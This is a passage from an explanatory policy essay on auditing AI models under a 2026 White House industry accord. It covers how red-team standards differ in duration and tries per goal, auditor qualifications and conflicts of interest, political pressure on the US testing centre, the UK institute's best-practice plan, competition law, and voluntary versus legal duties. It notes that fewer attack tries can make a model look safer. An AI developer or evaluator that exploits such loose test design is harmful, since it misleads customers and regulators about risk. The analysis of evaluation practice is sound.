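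Suppose one developer's standard requires a red team to attack for two weeks with one try per goal, and another's requires three months with hundreds of tries per goal. Both developers meet their own standards, and their auditors correctly confirm it. A customer such as the railway could not tell from the auditors' reports which model is safer. The first developer may even look better, because fewer tries produce a lower attack success rate.

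The sequence also creates a conflict of interest. A company that has an auditor in December and needs a standard by the end of January will be tempted to ask the auditor to help write it, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

### Who counts as an auditor

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, adds that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Such conflicts can arise when a firm reviews controls it helped to design, or when an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers take for an endorsement of the whole system.

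The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different trades. It could mean an accountancy firm that confirms from records that OpenAI's red team followed company policy, or a team like Ash that attacks the model for a month without asking who signed off the results. Desai thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither automatically qualifies somebody to assess every part of an AI system. The accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a scheme that tries to combine them, with an examination of a firm's security controls and technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

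Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from a rule that only accredited firms may audit. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules on auditors, partly to stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), by Smith, Link and colleagues at the audit firm EY, explains how boards can strengthen their oversight of AI. All three firms stand to gain from demand for audits, and accreditation could shut out small red teams that are good at finding flaws but cannot afford the paperwork.

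Their complaint is still sound, because anyone can confirm it by reading the accord. The remedy deserves more suspicion. Rules on conflicts of interest, and a requirement to disclose who paid for the audit and what it covered, would improve the audits without deciding in advance which profession gets the contracts.

### A testing centre close to the White House

A government laboratory could avoid the problem of developers paying their own auditors. The United States has such a laboratory, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), describes concerns about the centre's independence.

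The White House has a stake in what the centre finds. It promotes American AI abroad, and the June order includes the phrase "global AI dominance". It also negotiated the accord and would be embarrassed if a signatory's model did badly. The reporting line brings testers and policymakers closer together, whereas the Dutch central bank kept its testers apart from its supervisors. That closeness is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result, and a government that negotiates with AI companies has an obvious use for its own experts' advice.

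Suspected political influence on American test results would harm a common standard mainly by making other governments less willing to accept them. British or Japanese officials who suspect such influence will want to repeat the tests, and developers will face the duplicate work that mutual recognition was meant to prevent.

### Britain starts with practice

The British government has instead chosen to start with best practice. The UK's AI Security Institute published its plan on 12 October, a day after the news that its access was back. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute does not seek to impose requirements. It wants to work out best practice with developers and others, which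 "could later inform formal technical standards".

The American timetable of December set dates before anyone had agreed on the content, and it leaves each company to write its own standards. The British plan starts with the content and has the companies work on it together. This approach is better suited to producing comparable standards, and it lets people try a practice before a formal standards body spends years on it. A test that nobody has tried may prove unworkable, as the governments found in their joint exercises when they had to rewrite the instructions for their AI judges.

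But the plan depends on the companies at every stage. They must share their models and methods, and they can abandon a practice when it becomes inconvenient. A practice that needs every developer's consent may also be no stricter than the least willing developer will accept.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest two ways the institute could influence testing without compelling anyone. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software. If most testers adopted it, the industry would have a shared tool without a treaty. Testers could still make different choices about tries and judges, but those settings would be easier to record and compare. The institute could also help define what a competent assessor must be able to do, and the UK's national accreditation service could certify firms that meet the requirements. This would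 settle who counts as an auditor, which the accord left open. It would also help British firms win contracts, and the government has estimated that the country's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

### Rivals in one room

Competition law may be an obstacle whenever rivals write rules together. US law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement on how to count a successful attack would normally be safe, because it helps customers compare products and doesn't restrict anyone's sales. An agreement not to release a model until it passes a certain test is riskier, since it could keep products off the market. After the signing, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one"; such coordination would raise competition concerns if it extended to release dates.

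Competition law does not seem to have caused any of the setbacks of 2026. The government itself invited the companies to meet, and the task force's vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair in 2025 of the FTC, one of the two federal competition authorities. But an official's presence does not give the companies legal immunity. Competition law would become a serious obstacle if the signatories moved from measuring safety to setting a common pass mark. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier". If a government set the pace, the companies would not have to make such an agreement among themselves.

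There is firmer evidence that large companies gain an advantage by writing the rules. Scribner and colleagues reported Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the company leaders drafted a list of principles for the accord. The four layers suit a corporation that already has an internal audit department and independent directors, but a developer with 30 employees might have neither. Desai warns that smaller firms could be unable to afford the assurance process, though a company that sells the process is less likely than others to make it cheap.

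For now the burden falls on very few firms, since few can afford to train a frontier model. It could spread to others if the accord became law, which its text allows for, or if customers began to demand the same four layers from every supplier. The accord's omissions may be the larger problem. One politician and six companies signed it, and nobody signed on behalf of users, researchers or other governments. It names the risks of hacking and weapons but not false refund advice or biased answers, which public exercises found repeatedly.

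### Voluntary agreement or legal duty

The vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Speed is the best argument for this approach. The accord went from signature to dated commitments in about nine weeks. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. Companies can revise a voluntary practice when it stops working, and they have knowledge that legislators lack. BGR considers a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

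Voluntary access has also produced results. The UK institute has found flaws in models before their release, all through tests that the developers could have refused. However, researchers found public evidence for only about half of what companies had earlier promised the White House.

Supporters of legal duties reply that a developer that spends six extra weeks on red teaming may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas a law imposes the same delay on both. Duball cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" will reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Duball also summarises a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account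 is right, commercial pressure weakened the company's existing testing process, and a promise does little to prevent that kind of failure.

A government that regulates AI too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits leaves people exposed. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), calls this an evidence dilemma. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, is an attempt to avoid it. The law lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them. It also empowers public bodies to check developers' claims and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so the report's support for a law that lets developers write their own practices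 deserves some caution.

California's approach shares a weakness with the accord, because a developer that writes its own framework can still choose an easy test. In California, however, a false statement about the test can bring legal penalties. A law could go further without prescribing an attack success rate. It could guarantee qualified testers access for a minimum period, protect their right to publish, and leave the number of tries and the choice of judge to guidance that experts revise. Europe took roughly this path in banking when it made a tested voluntary method compulsory. Nobody has yet tested a method for AI as thoroughly, which is a reason to begin with access and honest disclosure.

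In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Depending on which laws it covered, it could suspend developers' duties under state law before anyone had measured whether those duties improved testing.
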